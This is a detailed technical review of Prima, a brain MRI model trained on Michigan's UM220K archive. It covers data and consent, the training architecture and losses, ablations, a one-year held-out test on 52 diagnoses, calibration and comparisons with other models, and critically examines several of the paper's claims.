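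The paper's claim is therefore wrong as stated, but a narrower one is defensible: UM220K had more MRI images than the Scottish collection, and a report for every study. The Scottish count appeared in a journal only in June 2026, four months after the Prima paper, although Sutherland, Nind and colleagues had already described the archive in *Platform enabling population-level imaging and data linkage in Scotland* (2024). They reported more than a petabyte of images of all kinds, drawn from a single national PACS that serves over five million people. Hollon's lab has since built a larger dataset than UM220K.

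### Consent, ethics approval and access

The University of Michigan's Institutional Review Board, which oversees research ethics, approved the use of the scans and reports. Doctors had ordered all the scans for ordinary care. The paper's ethics statement does not mention individual patient consent. US rules allow a review board to waive consent for some low-risk research on existing records. Contacting over 170,000 people, some of them two decades after their scan, would have been impractical.

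The team kept the images on a university server that complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and used HIPAA-compliant versions of the GPT models to read the reports.

The images are not public. Lyu and colleagues say they used them for this study with the institution's permission. Other researchers can ask Hollon for access, but the university may refuse to protect patient privacy or intellectual property. Any sharing requires a formal agreement and is limited to non-commercial academic research.

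The scans would not be safe to publish even with names removed, because a head MRI can include the face, and someone could reconstruct it from the slices and run it through facial recognition software. Camilleri and colleagues treat this as a serious risk and prohibit such reconstruction. They had to exclude 287 of the 1,000 CT and MRI series they sampled for checking because those series might have revealed private information.

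Scotland also used its scans without individual consent. Its dementia project involved no new contact with patients, according to *Brain Health Data Pilot*, a summary from the UK's Health Research Authority. The project needed approval from an ethics committee and a national privacy panel. The panel's approval alone took 210 days and required an application of more than 17,000 words, though later applicants have a shorter process.

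Approved researchers, including outsiders, work on the Scottish scans inside a secure computing environment. They can bring in their own software, but the data stays there, and staff check every result before it leaves.

Outsiders need an agreement with Michigan to access UM220K. The team has released Prima's code and parameters, so other hospitals can run the model on their own patients. But they cannot use the code or parameters to find out how many haematomas the keyword search missed, or whether the 47 unchecked labels are as reliable as the five Meissner reviewed.

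## How Prima was trained

Lyu and colleagues trained Prima in three stages. They first trained a network to compress small blocks of each scan. They then trained a larger model to match each whole study to the GPT-3.5 summary of its report. Finally, they trained a small network to produce the 52 diagnostic scores. Each later stage used the saved output of the previous one, so only the compression network processed the original images.

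### Compressing each sequence into blocks

The larger model consists of transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. A transformer takes in a list of items called tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. In a step called attention, each layer compares every token with every other and updates each one with information from the most relevant others. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons, so long lists require a lot of computation.

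Developers usually cut ordinary pictures into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each square as a token. In three dimensions, this produces far too many tokens. A volume 256 points wide in each direction, cut into cubes 8 points wide, gives 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 tokens. Each layer would make over a billion comparisons between tokens for a single sequence.

Hollon's team used larger, flatter blocks, 32 by 32 points across and four slices deep. A sequence of 32 slices, each 256 by 256 points, divides into 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 of these blocks, 64 times fewer than 32,768. The larger blocks account for a factor of eight, and the other factor of eight comes from using a sequence with 32 slices instead of 256. This example is close to the average in UM220K, which contains 3.2 billion blocks, or about 570 per sequence and 14,500 per study.

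Each block holds 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 brightness values. To reduce that number, the team trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses each block and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation of the original from the compressed version. Both are three-dimensional convolutional networks. Training reduces the average difference in brightness between the original block and the rebuilt one, so it needs no labels or reports. The encoder turns each block into a grid of 8 × 8 × 2 positions with two numbers at each, or 256 numbers, one-sixteenth as many as in the original block.

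The autoencoder also has a codebook of 8,192 learned patterns. During training, it rounds the encoder's output to the nearest entries in the codebook before the decoder rebuilds the block. In the usual version of this design, called a VQ-VAE, the rounding happens separately at each position of the grid, so a limited codebook can still describe a vast number of different blocks. Lyu and colleagues chose a codebook because the same anatomy and the same kinds of damage recur from patient to patient. Larger codebooks gave better reconstructions and less overfitting but required more computing, so the team settled on 8,192 entries as a compromise. According to the paper's methods, the transformers receive the 256 numbers as they were before rounding, so the codebook shaped how the encoder learned but doesn't force a patient's scan into a fixed set of patterns.

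Radiology departments take brain images in three planes: horizontal, parallel to the face, and vertical from front to back. A block from a horizontal sequence is thin from top to bottom, while one from a face-parallel sequence is thin from front to back. An encoder trained on unaltered blocks might have represented the same piece of brain quite differently in each plane. The team therefore shuffled the blocks' three axes at random during training, so that the encoder learned from anatomy in different orientations. Reconstructions improved, and the encoder produced nearly the same 256 numbers for blocks that differed only in orientation.

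The paper calls the encoder "invariant" to orientation, which is a little too strong. If the 256 numbers were identical in every orientation, the decoder would have no information about which way round to rebuild the block.

Once the autoencoder was good enough, the team saved the compressed version of every block and used only those from then on. This made the next stage computationally practical, but any detail the encoder had lost could not be recovered. Lyu and colleagues write that the compression removes "uninformative details". However, the training measured only errors in brightness, and a tiny bleed changes very few of a block's 4,096 values, so blurring it away would barely increase the measured error. The published reconstructions look nearly identical to the originals, which suggests that their general quality is good, but these examples don't show how often a very small lesion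 disappears.

### From blocks to one embedding

The next network, the sequence transformer, processes one sequence at a time. The team first used brightness to identify and discard blocks of empty background. They then appended 30 numbers to each remaining block's 256 to encode its position in the sequence, and three more to indicate the plane of the images. Without the position numbers, the transformer would have no information about how the blocks were arranged.

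The sequence transformer also receives the sequence's name, such as "Ax_T2_FLAIR", because the same brightness can mean different things on different sequences, as with fluid on T2 and FLAIR images. The team used a small three-layer transformer to process the name letter by letter, since hospitals label their sequences in too many ways for a fixed list of names to work. They trained it beforehand, in about a day, to match names to images, and it learned to give similar representations to names of the same plane and type.

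The sequence transformer has 15 layers. It takes in the blocks, the name and 20 registers, which are extra tokens with no image content. In these layers, the registers gather information from the whole sequence. The model then joins the 20 registers and condenses them into 1,024 numbers that summarize the sequence. The same transformer handles every kind of sequence, which keeps the model small.

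A second network, the four-layer study transformer, combines these summaries. It also receives the name of the examination, such as "MRI BRAIN WITH AND WITHOUT CONTRAST", and ten registers. The ten registers, joined end to end, form Prima's study embedding of 10,240 numbers. The study transformer can take any number of sequences in any combination, so Prima, unlike earlier models, doesn't depend on a single common sequence.

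Together the two transformers have 56.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This count leaves out the autoencoder.

Splitting the work between two levels greatly reduces computation. For example, a study of 25 sequences with 570 blocks each has 14,250 blocks in total. A single transformer that took them all at once would make about 203 million comparisons per layer. Processing each sequence separately takes about 8 million, 25 times fewer, and the study transformer adds very few because it has only a few dozen tokens.

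The saving limits how Prima can compare sequences, because it reduces each one to 1,024 numbers before combining them. The study transformer can combine a sign of swelling from the FLAIR images with a sign of a bright, enhancing core from the contrast images, but it can't compare the same spot on both, as a radiologist would. The design is still a clear advance on the London model, which could not combine sequences at all.

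Hollon's lab later loosened the restriction. *Towards Scalable Language-Image Pre-training for 3D Medical Imaging* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HLIP, a model in which blocks from different sequences interact directly at a few layers. Neuro-VL, the model in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), uses a similar arrangement but keeps Prima's way of summarising reports.

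### Matching studies to reports

The two transformers learned from the reports through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of a matching scan and report together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The team followed the training method used for OpenAI's CLIP.

This also requires an embedding of the text, for which the team used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They first trained it for about a day to predict the next word in Michigan's radiology reports, which made the later training more efficient. They also found it essential to keep adjusting GPT-2 during the matching.

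For the comparison, the model reduces the scan's embedding and the report's embedding to 128 numbers each and calculates their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In a batch of k studies, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between scan i and report j, so that sᵢᵢ is the similarity between a scan and its own report. The training then minimises this loss:

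L(scan) = −(1/k) Σᵢ log [ exp(a·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a·sᵢⱼ) ]

L(report) = −(1/k) Σᵢ log [ exp(a·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a·sⱼᵢ) ]

L(match) = L(scan) + L(report)

The fraction in the first line is the probability that the model gives to the correct report for scan i, among all k reports. The negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The second line does the same for each report, with the scans as the options. The factor a controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

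Here is an example with three studies and a set to 10. The correct matches lie on the diagonal.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Probability given to the correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Scan 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Scan 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 24% |

Scan 3 is closer to report 2 than to its own report. Exponentiating its three similarities gives exp(2) = 7.4, exp(4) = 54.6 and exp(3) = 20.1, so the correct report gets 20.1 out of 82.1, or 24%. The negative logarithm of that is 1.408, compared with 0.025 for scan 1 and 0.143 for scan 2, and the average of the three is 0.525. Matching reports to scans instead gives 0.218. Adding the two gives a total loss of 0.743, compared with about 2.2 for random guessing.

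Nearly all of the loss on the scan side comes from scan 3, so the next adjustment will mostly affect that scan. If training raises its similarity to its own report from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers its similarity to report 2 from 0.4 to 0.2, the total loss falls to 0.126. To make such changes across hundreds of thousands of studies, the model has to find features in the images that correspond to what radiologists wrote.

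The paper gives the factor a as exp(τ), with τ starting at 0.07, so a would start at about 1.07. At that setting, scan 1's own report in the example would get a probability of only 45%, even though the scan matches it far better than the other reports. CLIP's developers divided the similarities by 0.07, which makes a about 14. The paper's formula may contain a mistake. The starting value matters less because the team let the factor change during training, which they found significantly improved the results.

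### Normal scans and other complications

Contrastive training treats every report in the batch except the scan's own as a wrong answer. If a batch contains five studies with no significant abnormality, their summaries are practically the same, yet the loss penalises the model for failing to tell them apart.

About 40% of the training studies were normal, so the team showed the model each abnormal study four times as often as each normal one. This reduced the normal share to about one in seven. The same problem must remain to some extent for common findings, since many older patients' summaries list little more than brain shrinkage and small vessel disease.

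The team also varied the training data at random. They shuffled the findings in a summary, left out some blocks or whole sequences, replaced some sequence names with "unk" (for "unknown"), and changed the brightness threshold for discarding background. Such changes make it harder for a network to memorise particular studies. They also prepare it for hospital data, in which sequences are often missing or oddly named.

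### The patient-discrimination loss

The matching loss judges a study as a whole, so the sequence transformer gets only indirect guidance on any one sequence. The team added a second loss that applies to the sequences directly. All the sequences in a study show the same brain, so their summaries should resemble each other more than they resemble those of other patients:

L(patient) = average over all sequences of −log [ Σ(same study) exp(b·u) / Σ(whole batch) exp(b·u) ]

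Here u is the similarity between the summaries of two sequences, and b is another adjustable factor, which starts at 10. The top of the fraction adds up a sequence's similarities within its own study, and the bottom adds up its similarities to every sequence in the batch. The loss is low when sequences from the same study cluster together. Calculating it requires no reports, only a record of which sequences belong to the same study.

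The full training objective gives this second loss a small weight:

L(total) = L(match) + 0.03 × L(patient)

Even at that weight, the patient-discrimination loss made training much faster. For studies held back from training, the team tracked how often the correct report was among Prima's top five choices out of 254. With the loss, Prima reached the same success rate in at most about a fifth of the steps. The final training run took about 50 days, so if that ratio held, it would have taken about 250 days or more without the loss. Lyu and colleagues present this as a gain in speed and do not give a diagnostic AUROC for a model that lacks only this loss.

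A patient's anatomy is the same on every sequence, but a fresh stroke may show on only some of them. A loss that makes the summaries alike could therefore encourage the model to record the shape of the head and neglect the stroke. The loss's small weight presumably limits this effect, and the matching loss encourages the model to record the stroke because the report mentions it.

Gordaliza, Banus and colleagues (2026) handled the same problem more explicitly in *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges*. They split their model's internal representation into two parts, one for the anatomy that all of a patient's images share and one for what only some images show, including disease.

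### Learning the 52 diagnoses

After the matching stage, the team froze both transformers and trained a classifier, a plain three-layer network that turns the 10,240 numbers in a study embedding into the 52 scores. The team used GPT-4's yes-or-no labels only at this stage, so errors in them could affect the classifier but not the embeddings. The paper's main result of 92.0% comes from a second version of the classifier, which also received an embedding of the patient's clinical history.

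For each diagnosis, the classifier's loss on one patient is:

−[ p·y·log(ŷ) + (1 − y)·log(1 − ŷ) ]

Here y is 1 if the label is yes and 0 if it is no, ŷ is the classifier's score, and p is the extra weight for patients who have the condition. The team set p to the number of training studies without the condition divided by the number with it. A condition present in a tenth of studies has a weight of 9, and Dandy-Walker malformation, with 335 cases, has a weight of 659.

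If the classifier gives a score of 0.1 to a patient who has the malformation, the loss is 659 × 2.3, or about 1,500. If it gives 0.9 to a patient without the malformation, the loss is 2.3. The weight of 659 makes the 335 positive studies count as much in total as the other 220,812.

The weighting also magnifies mistakes in the labels. A study wrongly labelled as Dandy-Walker malformation counts as much in training as 659 correctly labelled negatives. The accuracy of GPT-4's positive answers therefore matters most for rare diagnoses.

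One classifier learned all 52 diagnoses together, so it could pick up the relationships between them. Patients with a drainage catheter often have enlarged fluid spaces, and brain tumours often press on nearby tissue. Lyu and colleagues found that the scores reproduced these patterns. This is useful for listing possible diagnoses, but it also means that a high score for one condition may partly reflect signs of another.

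### Testing the design choices

The team changed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered, a procedure called ablation. The table gives the mean AUROC across the 52 diagnoses for each version, tested without clinical history.

| Version | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prima | 90.11% |
| No sequence names | 89.88% |
| No examination name | 89.33% |
| Full reports instead of summaries | 87.54% |
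| Flat transformer | 85.55% |
| Flat transformer, stripped down | 84.06% |
| 3D convolutional encoder | 79.36% |
| 2D convolutional encoder | 74.85% |

Removing the names made little difference. Prima can evidently get most of the necessary information from the images, probably partly because the team hid some of the names during training. This matters for use at other hospitals, where naming habits will differ.

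The flat transformer replaced Prima's two levels with a single 15-layer network that took in every block from every sequence at once. It also lacked the sequence names, the patient-discrimination loss and the random removal of blocks and sequences. Its AUROC was about 4.6 points lower than Prima's, which means Prima ranked about a third fewer pairs of patients in the wrong order. The flat transformer overfitted, which the team attributes to its lack of built-in information about how an MRI study is organised.

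All these figures come from the patients in the one-year test. If the team used them to choose the final design, Prima's result would look slightly better than it should, because the best of several versions tends to have benefited from luck. The effect is probably tiny, since the gaps between the main alternatives are so large.

The poor results of the convolutional encoders are harder to interpret. One version encoded each slice separately, and the other encoded each sequence as a whole. Both used fairly small networks, because a study has over 1,000 images and the graphics processors (GPUs) ran out of memory.

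Another of the team's experiments suggests that treating a scan as a stack of flat pictures can work much better than it did in the slice-by-slice network, which scored 74.85%. The team took BLIP-2, a general-purpose model for ordinary two-dimensional pictures, averaged its embeddings of all the slices in a study, and trained only the final classifier on UM220K. The mean AUROC was 88.0%, 13 points above the slice-by-slice network and two below Prima. The result also suggests that much of Prima's diagnostic performance could come from UM220K's labels and a good general image model, without 50 days of specialised training.

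Gordaliza and colleagues won tracks in two contests for brain MRI models at a 2025 conference, and they found that no transformer matched the best convolutional networks in either. In one contest, convolutional models had 8% higher accuracy than transformers on classification tasks. The team's model for the other contest had 20 million parameters and took about 36 GPU-hours to train, while comparable transformers took 100 to 1,000.

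The two findings are compatible. UM220K has 5.6 million sequences, about 49 times as many as the 114,570 image volumes in the larger contest dataset. Transformers have fewer assumptions about images built into their design, so they generally need more examples, and Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that even 100,000 volumes are too few. The contests also involved different tasks, such as outlining tumours, and their models were not trained on radiology reports. Prima is also only partly a transformer, since its block encoder is a convolutional network.

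### A retest of the two-level design

The strongest reason for caution about the flat-transformer result comes from Hollon's own lab. Zhao and colleagues retrained Prima using its original method on about 220,000 Michigan studies and compared it with a standard flat transformer trained on the same studies. They tested both on 18,343 public studies of healthy people and of patients with strokes or one of three kinds of tumour. The test was zero-shot, meaning neither model was trained for the task. Each measured how well a scan matched a sentence naming the disease.

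The results are given as balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each group, averaged across the groups. Prima scored 75.9% at telling diseased from healthy brains and the flat transformer scored 75.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Prima scored 31.6% at choosing among all five groups and the flat transformer scored 43.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. Prima's two-level design, which had seemed to help in the ablation, gave no advantage on the first task and did clearly worse on the second.

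The two experiments differed in several ways. Zhao and colleagues' flat transformer worked on the images instead of compressed blocks, and it started from a network that other researchers had trained on ordinary pictures. The public scans came from outside Michigan, and some had the skull digitally removed. A zero-shot test also depends heavily on the wording of the sentence, whereas Prima's main results rely on a trained classifier. The retest therefore doesn't overturn the ablation, but it suggests that the flat version in the Prima paper did badly partly for reasons other than being flat, perhaps because it was trained from scratch on compressed blocks.

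There is stronger evidence for the general idea of following the structure of a study. In HLIP, most layers compare blocks only within a sequence, while four of the 12 compare them across the whole study. This design performed better than versions with no study-wide layers or only study-wide layers. HLIP scored 63.9% on the five-way task, twice Prima's result. Prima may therefore have done worse because it combines the sequences so late.

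### More data and the cost of training

The team also trained Prima on 10%, 20% and 50% of the studies in UM220K. Performance improved with each increase in data and was still rising at the full 221,147 studies. Lyu and colleagues conclude that more scans would improve Prima further, even without making the model larger.

That is likely, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. The smaller versions had fewer studies for both the matching stage and the classifier, so the gains may come from better embeddings, more labelled examples, or both. For example, a tenth of UM220K would contain only about 34 cases of Dandy-Walker malformation, very few for training a classifier. Errors in the labels also limit how high the measured AUROC can go, however many scans the team adds.

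More data will also be slow to come from a single hospital system. Going from half of UM220K to all of it took over 110,000 extra studies. The next doubling would take 221,000 more, or about six years at the rate Michigan's archive has been growing, unless several health systems pool their scans. Zhao and colleagues add that scale alone is not enough. On a subset of their public test, a general biomedical model that had never trained on the Michigan archive was better at naming the disease than both Prima and the flat transformer, provided someone first picked out the slices containing the lesion.

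The final training run took about 50 days on eight Nvidia L40S GPUs, or about 9,600 GPU-hours. The eight GPUs were in one machine of the university's computing cluster. The team had six such machines and used the others to test alternative designs at the same time. This is a modest amount of hardware for a foundation model. Once trained, Prima needs only seconds per study on a single GPU.

Training Prima took 50 days per run, which is slow for a research group that wants to test new ideas, and the model was still getting better at matching scans to reports when the run ended. HLIP trained in about one day on eight similar GPUs, partly because it used only ten randomly chosen sequences from a study at each step. Faster training also made larger batches practical. Zhao and colleagues found that larger batches, which give the model more wrong reports to rule out for each scan, improved accuracy.

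## The one-year test on 52 diagnoses, June 2023 to May 2024

The scans in UM220K end on 30 May 2023. To test Prima on later patients, Lyu and colleagues took the brain MRIs that Michigan Medicine performed from 1 June 2023 to 30 May 2024 and compared Prima's 52 scores for each study with labels taken from the radiologist's report. The test was offline, so it had no effect on care.

### Which scans the test included

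The team applied the same filters to the test as to UM220K, so a study needed a report, at least two sequences and uncorrupted files. In the training archive, these rules had removed about a fifth of the search results. The paper says the test included all patients "without exclusion". That phrase fits the patients better than the studies, since the team left nobody out because of age, disease, scanner or protocol, and did not pick out textbook cases.

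Lyu and colleagues give the number of studies as 29,431 in the journal abstract, but in the preprints they give it as 29,435 in some places and 29,438 in another, differences too small to matter. They also describe the 29,435 as "patients" in one passage of the preprints and "MRI studies" in another. "Studies" must be right, because people with brain tumours or multiple sclerosis often have several scans a year, so there were fewer people than studies.

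In their first preprint, Lyu and colleagues called the test "prospective", a word usually used for studies that follow patients as they arrive. In the main text of the December 2025 revision, they changed this to the more accurate "clinical, offline". The team could run all 29,438 studies through Prima in about 75 minutes on one GPU, and one later version of the test used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, after the test year had ended. In *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested the lab's next model on scans from the same year and called them "prospective and temporally held-out". "Temporally held-out" also describes Prima's test well, because every test scan was newer than every training scan.

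### The sample-size calculation

The team calculated that it needed at least 22,338 studies. The calculation was for telling normal scans from abnormal ones, not for the 52 diagnoses. It used the AUROC of 0.78 from Gauriau and colleagues' FLAIR model as the expected performance of both that model and Prima, with a margin of 2 percentage points, a 1% risk of a false positive result and a 90% chance of detecting a true one. The standard formula then gives:

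n per group = (2.326 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 / 0.02² ≈ 11,169

The total for two groups is 22,338. But the formula is for a trial that compares two groups of patients, and this test had only one. It also requires a proportion, such as the share of patients classified correctly, and an AUROC is not a proportion. The team said the calculation was for showing superiority, but its inputs assume that the two models perform equally well. The result fits a different aim, showing that Prima is no more than 2 points worse.

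These problems do little harm for the common diagnoses, because over 29,000 studies is a large sample. For rare diagnoses, the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the number of patients who have the condition. If Dandy-Walker malformation was as common in the test year as in UM220K, there were only about 45 cases. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 98.5% based on 45 cases could be off by about 2.5 points in either direction.

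### Results from the images alone

Prima had a mean AUROC of 90.1 ± 5.0% when given the images without the patient's history. The 5.0 appears to be the spread across the 52 diagnoses, not the uncertainty in the mean. The scores ranged from 76.4% for arachnoid cysts to 98.5% for Dandy-Walker malformation.

| Group of diagnoses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Developmental malformations | 96.7% |
| Inflammatory diseases | 95.2% |
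| Childhood tumours | 95.0% |
| Spine | 94.3% |
| Traces of surgery | 93.5% |
| Adult tumours | 92.3% |
| Fluid spaces of the brain | 90.6% |
| Structural changes | 89.0% |
| Pituitary region | 88.9% |
| Strokes and other poor blood supply | 88.5% |
| Bleeds | 87.7% |
| Injuries | 86.6% |
| Malformed blood vessels | 85.3% |
| Infections | 85.0% |
| Cysts | 77.5% |

These group averages must come from the version of Prima without clinical history, though the paper doesn't state this. With the history, no diagnosis scored below 78.3%, so the cysts could not have averaged 77.5%.

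Prima did best on conditions that change the brain's shape or leave a distinctive pattern. It did worse on several groups that include emergencies, such as strokes, bleeds, injuries and infections. When one patient had a bleed and another didn't, Prima ranked the wrong patient higher about one time in eight. That is a drawback for a tool meant to help find urgent scans, and it doesn't show in the overall mean, which gives a harmless cyst the same weight as a stroke.

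Prima probably scored low on arachnoid cysts because they are hard for it to detect. They contain fluid that looks much like the normal fluid around the brain, and a small one changes little else. Errors in the labels probably don't explain the score. Meissner had agreed with every positive label that GPT-4 gave for this diagnosis. Radiologists may leave some harmless cysts out of their reports, but a few unrecorded cysts among tens of thousands of negative studies would barely change the AUROC.

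### What the clinical history added

Radiologists know why a doctor ordered a scan, so the team gave the second version of the classifier that information too. GPT-4o-mini extracted the clinical history and the reason for the examination, and another OpenAI model turned the text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. They joined these to the 10,240 numbers from the images and trained a new classifier on all 11,776.

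The mean AUROC rose 2 points to 92.1 ± 5.5% (92.0% in the abstract), which means that Prima misranked about a fifth fewer pairs of scans. High-grade gliomas now had the best score, 99.7%, while arachnoid cysts again had the worst, 78.3%.

The main text reports AUROCs and leaves other measures of classification to a supplementary table. We can roughly convert an AUROC to sensitivity if we assume that the scores of patients with and without a condition form two bell curves of equal width. If a hospital sets the cut-off so that it wrongly flags a tenth of the patients without the condition, a model with an AUROC of 90.1% would catch about 70 of every 100 patients who have it, and one with 92.1% would catch about 76. For arachnoid cysts, Prima would catch only 43. Its real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but a model with an AUROC above 90% can still miss many patients.

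The source of the clinical history is also unclear. According to the main text, it came from the patient's electronic medical record, but according to the methods, GPT-4o-mini extracted it from the radiology report, which is also the source of the labels. A report usually begins with the reason for the scan, which was known before anyone looked at the images. Copying only that part would not have revealed the findings, but if GPT-4o-mini sometimes included a phrase from the radiologist's conclusions, the classifier received part of the answer. The methods describe no check for this.

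Even a perfect extract can name the disease. For a patient under treatment, the reason for the scan may be "glioblastoma, assess response". The classifier can fairly use this, since a radiologist or a tool in a real hospital would have it too. But the radiologist is then likely to write "glioblastoma" in the report, and GPT-4 will label the study as a high-grade glioma, so the classifier can get such a patient right from the history.

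The result for high-grade gliomas fits this explanation, because a tumour's grade depends heavily on a biopsy and the history often records what the biopsy found. No diagnosis scored above 98.5% from images alone, so Prima ranked at least 1.5% of the pairs for high-grade glioma wrongly. Adding the history reduced that to 0.3%.

The 92% is therefore a reasonable estimate for Michigan's usual mix of new and returning patients, but probably too high for undiagnosed patients. The 90.1% from images alone is a safer estimate for them, though many of those scans also came from people already in treatment, with visible traces of surgery. The team compared images alone with images plus history, but did not train a third classifier on history alone, which would have shown how many of the diagnoses could have been predicted without a scan.

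### Patients who were also in the training data

The team split its data by date and describes no step in its methods to keep patients from appearing in both the training and test data. UM220K has about 1.3 studies per patient, and people with long-term brain disease are the most likely to return for another scan. Some patients scanned in the test year almost certainly had earlier scans in the training data.

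This overlap could raise the results. A brain's shape is fairly distinctive, and the patient-discrimination loss trained Prima to represent what all of a patient's sequences have in common. If Prima recognised a returning patient's anatomy, it could score the new scan partly from what it had learned from the old one. Many of the 52 labels, such as a malformation or a past craniotomy, apply for life. The overlap may also have helped in the retrieval test for Dandy-Walker malformation, since some of the matching older studies could have been earlier scans of the same patient.

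Prima's score on arachnoid cysts is evidence against a large effect from the overlap. These cysts also usually persist for years, so a model that relied on recognising patients should have done well on them, but Prima scored lowest on them. Prima also trained on over 170,000 patients, usually with just one or two studies from each, which makes memorising individuals difficult. The overlap probably raised the AUROC somewhat, but the published results don't provide a good way to estimate by how much.

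The overlap is realistic for a hospital in Michigan's health system, because its future patients will also include people whose old scans Prima trained on. A hospital elsewhere would have no such patients and should expect somewhat lower performance for this reason alone. The team could test this without new data by calculating the AUROC separately for patients who had no scan before June 2023.

### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

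A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the condition, so about 90% of patients with a score of 0.9 should have it. Lyu and colleagues call Prima well calibrated based on a different comparison. They grouped the scores into ten equal ranges and compared the scores in each range with the balanced accuracy there, which gives equal weight to patients with and without a condition.

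This suits a classifier trained with extra weight on rare diseases, but a doctor can't read its scores as ordinary probabilities. For Dandy-Walker malformation, which has a weight of 659, a score of 0.9 from a perfectly fitted classifier would mean odds of 9 to 1 in the weighted data. Dividing by 659 gives the real odds, about 1 to 73, so about one patient in 74 with that score would have the malformation. For a condition present in a tenth of studies, the weight is 9, and the same score would mean a probability of 50%.

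A hospital that wanted to show doctors a percentage would first have to convert the scores separately for each diagnosis. It would also need to know how common each condition is among its own patients.

### Withheld sequences and missed lesions

The team also removed some sequences from each study and ran Prima again. Without the T2 and FLAIR images, performance fell most for viral encephalitis (an infection of the brain), colloid cysts, large strokes and swelling. Without the T1 images, including those taken after contrast, it fell most for intracranial hypotension (low fluid pressure around the brain), meningiomas, pituitary tumours and metastases. Radiologists rely on the same images for many of these conditions, so the pattern is good evidence that Prima uses real signs of disease.

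However, even the largest drops were only about 3 percentage points. This is reassuring for hospitals whose scans are incomplete, but a little surprising, since a small metastasis may be visible only after contrast. The drops were small partly because other sequences show related signs, such as the swelling around a tumour. Prima may also pick up hints from the type of examination. A pituitary protocol shows that a doctor suspected a pituitary problem, and removing the T1 images doesn't hide which protocol was used. Removing the examination's name had lowered Prima's performance by less than a point on average, but the remaining sequences still reveal much of the protocol.

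The paper gives a few examples of Prima failing when it had only one sequence to work from. It found a tumour of the balance nerve on an ordinary contrast image of the brain but missed it on a specialised scan of the inner ear. Lyu and colleagues attribute the miss to the rarity of such scans in UM220K and to poor contrast between the tumour and the brain. Prima also had trouble with images that show only part of the brain. The team suspects this is because the numbers that encode each block's position give its place in the image rather than in the anatomy.

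In another patient, Prima found blood around the brain on a contrast T1 image but struggled on a T2* image, where blood looks dark. This failure is more worrying because radiologists use T2*, a type of gradient-echo sequence, specifically to look for blood. It might help explain Prima's below-average results for bleeds, although one example can't show how common the problem is.

### Comparisons with other AI models

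In the first comparison, the team tested three families of models zero-shot: CLIP and its relatives, LLaVA and its relatives, and Med-Flamingo, a medical model that can take several images in one prompt. For each diagnosis, the team drew up to 100 patients who had the condition and an equal number who didn't.

The rival models accept only flat images, so Hollon chose the most informative type of sequence for each diagnosis. The CLIP and LLaVA models scored every slice, and the highest score became the patient's result. Med-Flamingo received all the slices together. The team tried several prompts and reported the best one for each model and diagnosis. This favoured the rivals, since choosing a prompt after seeing the results tends to select scores that are high partly by chance.

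The second comparison was closer. The team repeated the BLIP-2 experiment with four other CLIP-type models, again averaging the slice embeddings and training a classifier on UM220K. The table gives the mean AUROC across the 52 diagnoses in both tests.

| Model | Zero-shot | With a classifier trained on UM220K |
|---|---|---|
| Prima, images alone | 75.7% | 90.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48.3% | 88.0% |
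| CLIP, large version | 47.4% | 87.8% |
| PubMedCLIP | 48.8% | 87.7% |
| CLIP, base version | 49.9% | 85.6% |

In the zero-shot test, the CLIP-type models did no better than guessing, which makes them a weak comparison for Prima. According to the main text, Prima outperformed all the models, but a figure caption has the narrower claim that it beat them on "the majority of tasks", even when the team picked the best model in each family for each diagnosis. Prima's lead is hardly surprising, because it had trained on Michigan's scans and reports and the others had not.

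In the first preprint, Lyu and colleagues wrote that Prima beat the other models "by over 30%". They had apparently compared Prima's trained classifier with models that had no training for the task. In the revision, they dropped the 30% claim and made the comparison much fairer by testing Prima zero-shot as well.

Training on Michigan's labels brought all five rival classifiers within 2 to 5 points of Prima. Four of them scored within 0.3 points of each other, although two are medical models and two are general ones, so their earlier training evidently made little difference.

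None of the rivals received the clinical history, so the fair comparison is Prima's 90.1% without it against BLIP-2's 88.0%. In the journal abstract, however, Lyu and colleagues put Prima's 92.0% with the history beside their claim that it outperforms other models. Prima's lead in the fair comparison means about a sixth fewer wrongly ranked pairs than BLIP-2. The rivals might have come closer with a better way of combining slices, because a lesion visible on only three slices almost disappears in an average over a whole study.

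OpenAI's GPT models have no score because they refused to give diagnoses from MRI images. Hollon's lab later compared its next model with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Kondepudi and colleagues describe.

### No radiologists in the comparison

The test counted Prima's answer as correct if it matched GPT-4's reading of the original radiologist's report. No radiologist read the same scans under the same conditions, so the test can't show whether Prima is better or worse than a radiologist.

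Under that standard, Prima could not get credit for improving on the radiologist, because a high score for something the radiologist had overlooked counted as a mistake. GPT-4's labelling errors can also lower Prima's measured performance. In Meissner's check, about a fifth of GPT-4's positive labels for Chiari malformation were wrong. If the same was true in the test year, and the wrongly labelled patients' scans looked like those of other patients without the condition, even a perfect model would have an AUROC of only about 90% for Chiari malformation.

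Other errors could raise the result, because the team labelled the training and test reports in the same way and any systematic mistake would appear in both. For example, if radiologists tended to describe mild cases of a disease in words that the keyword search misses, the classifier would learn to give mild cases low scores, and the test would count those scores as correct.

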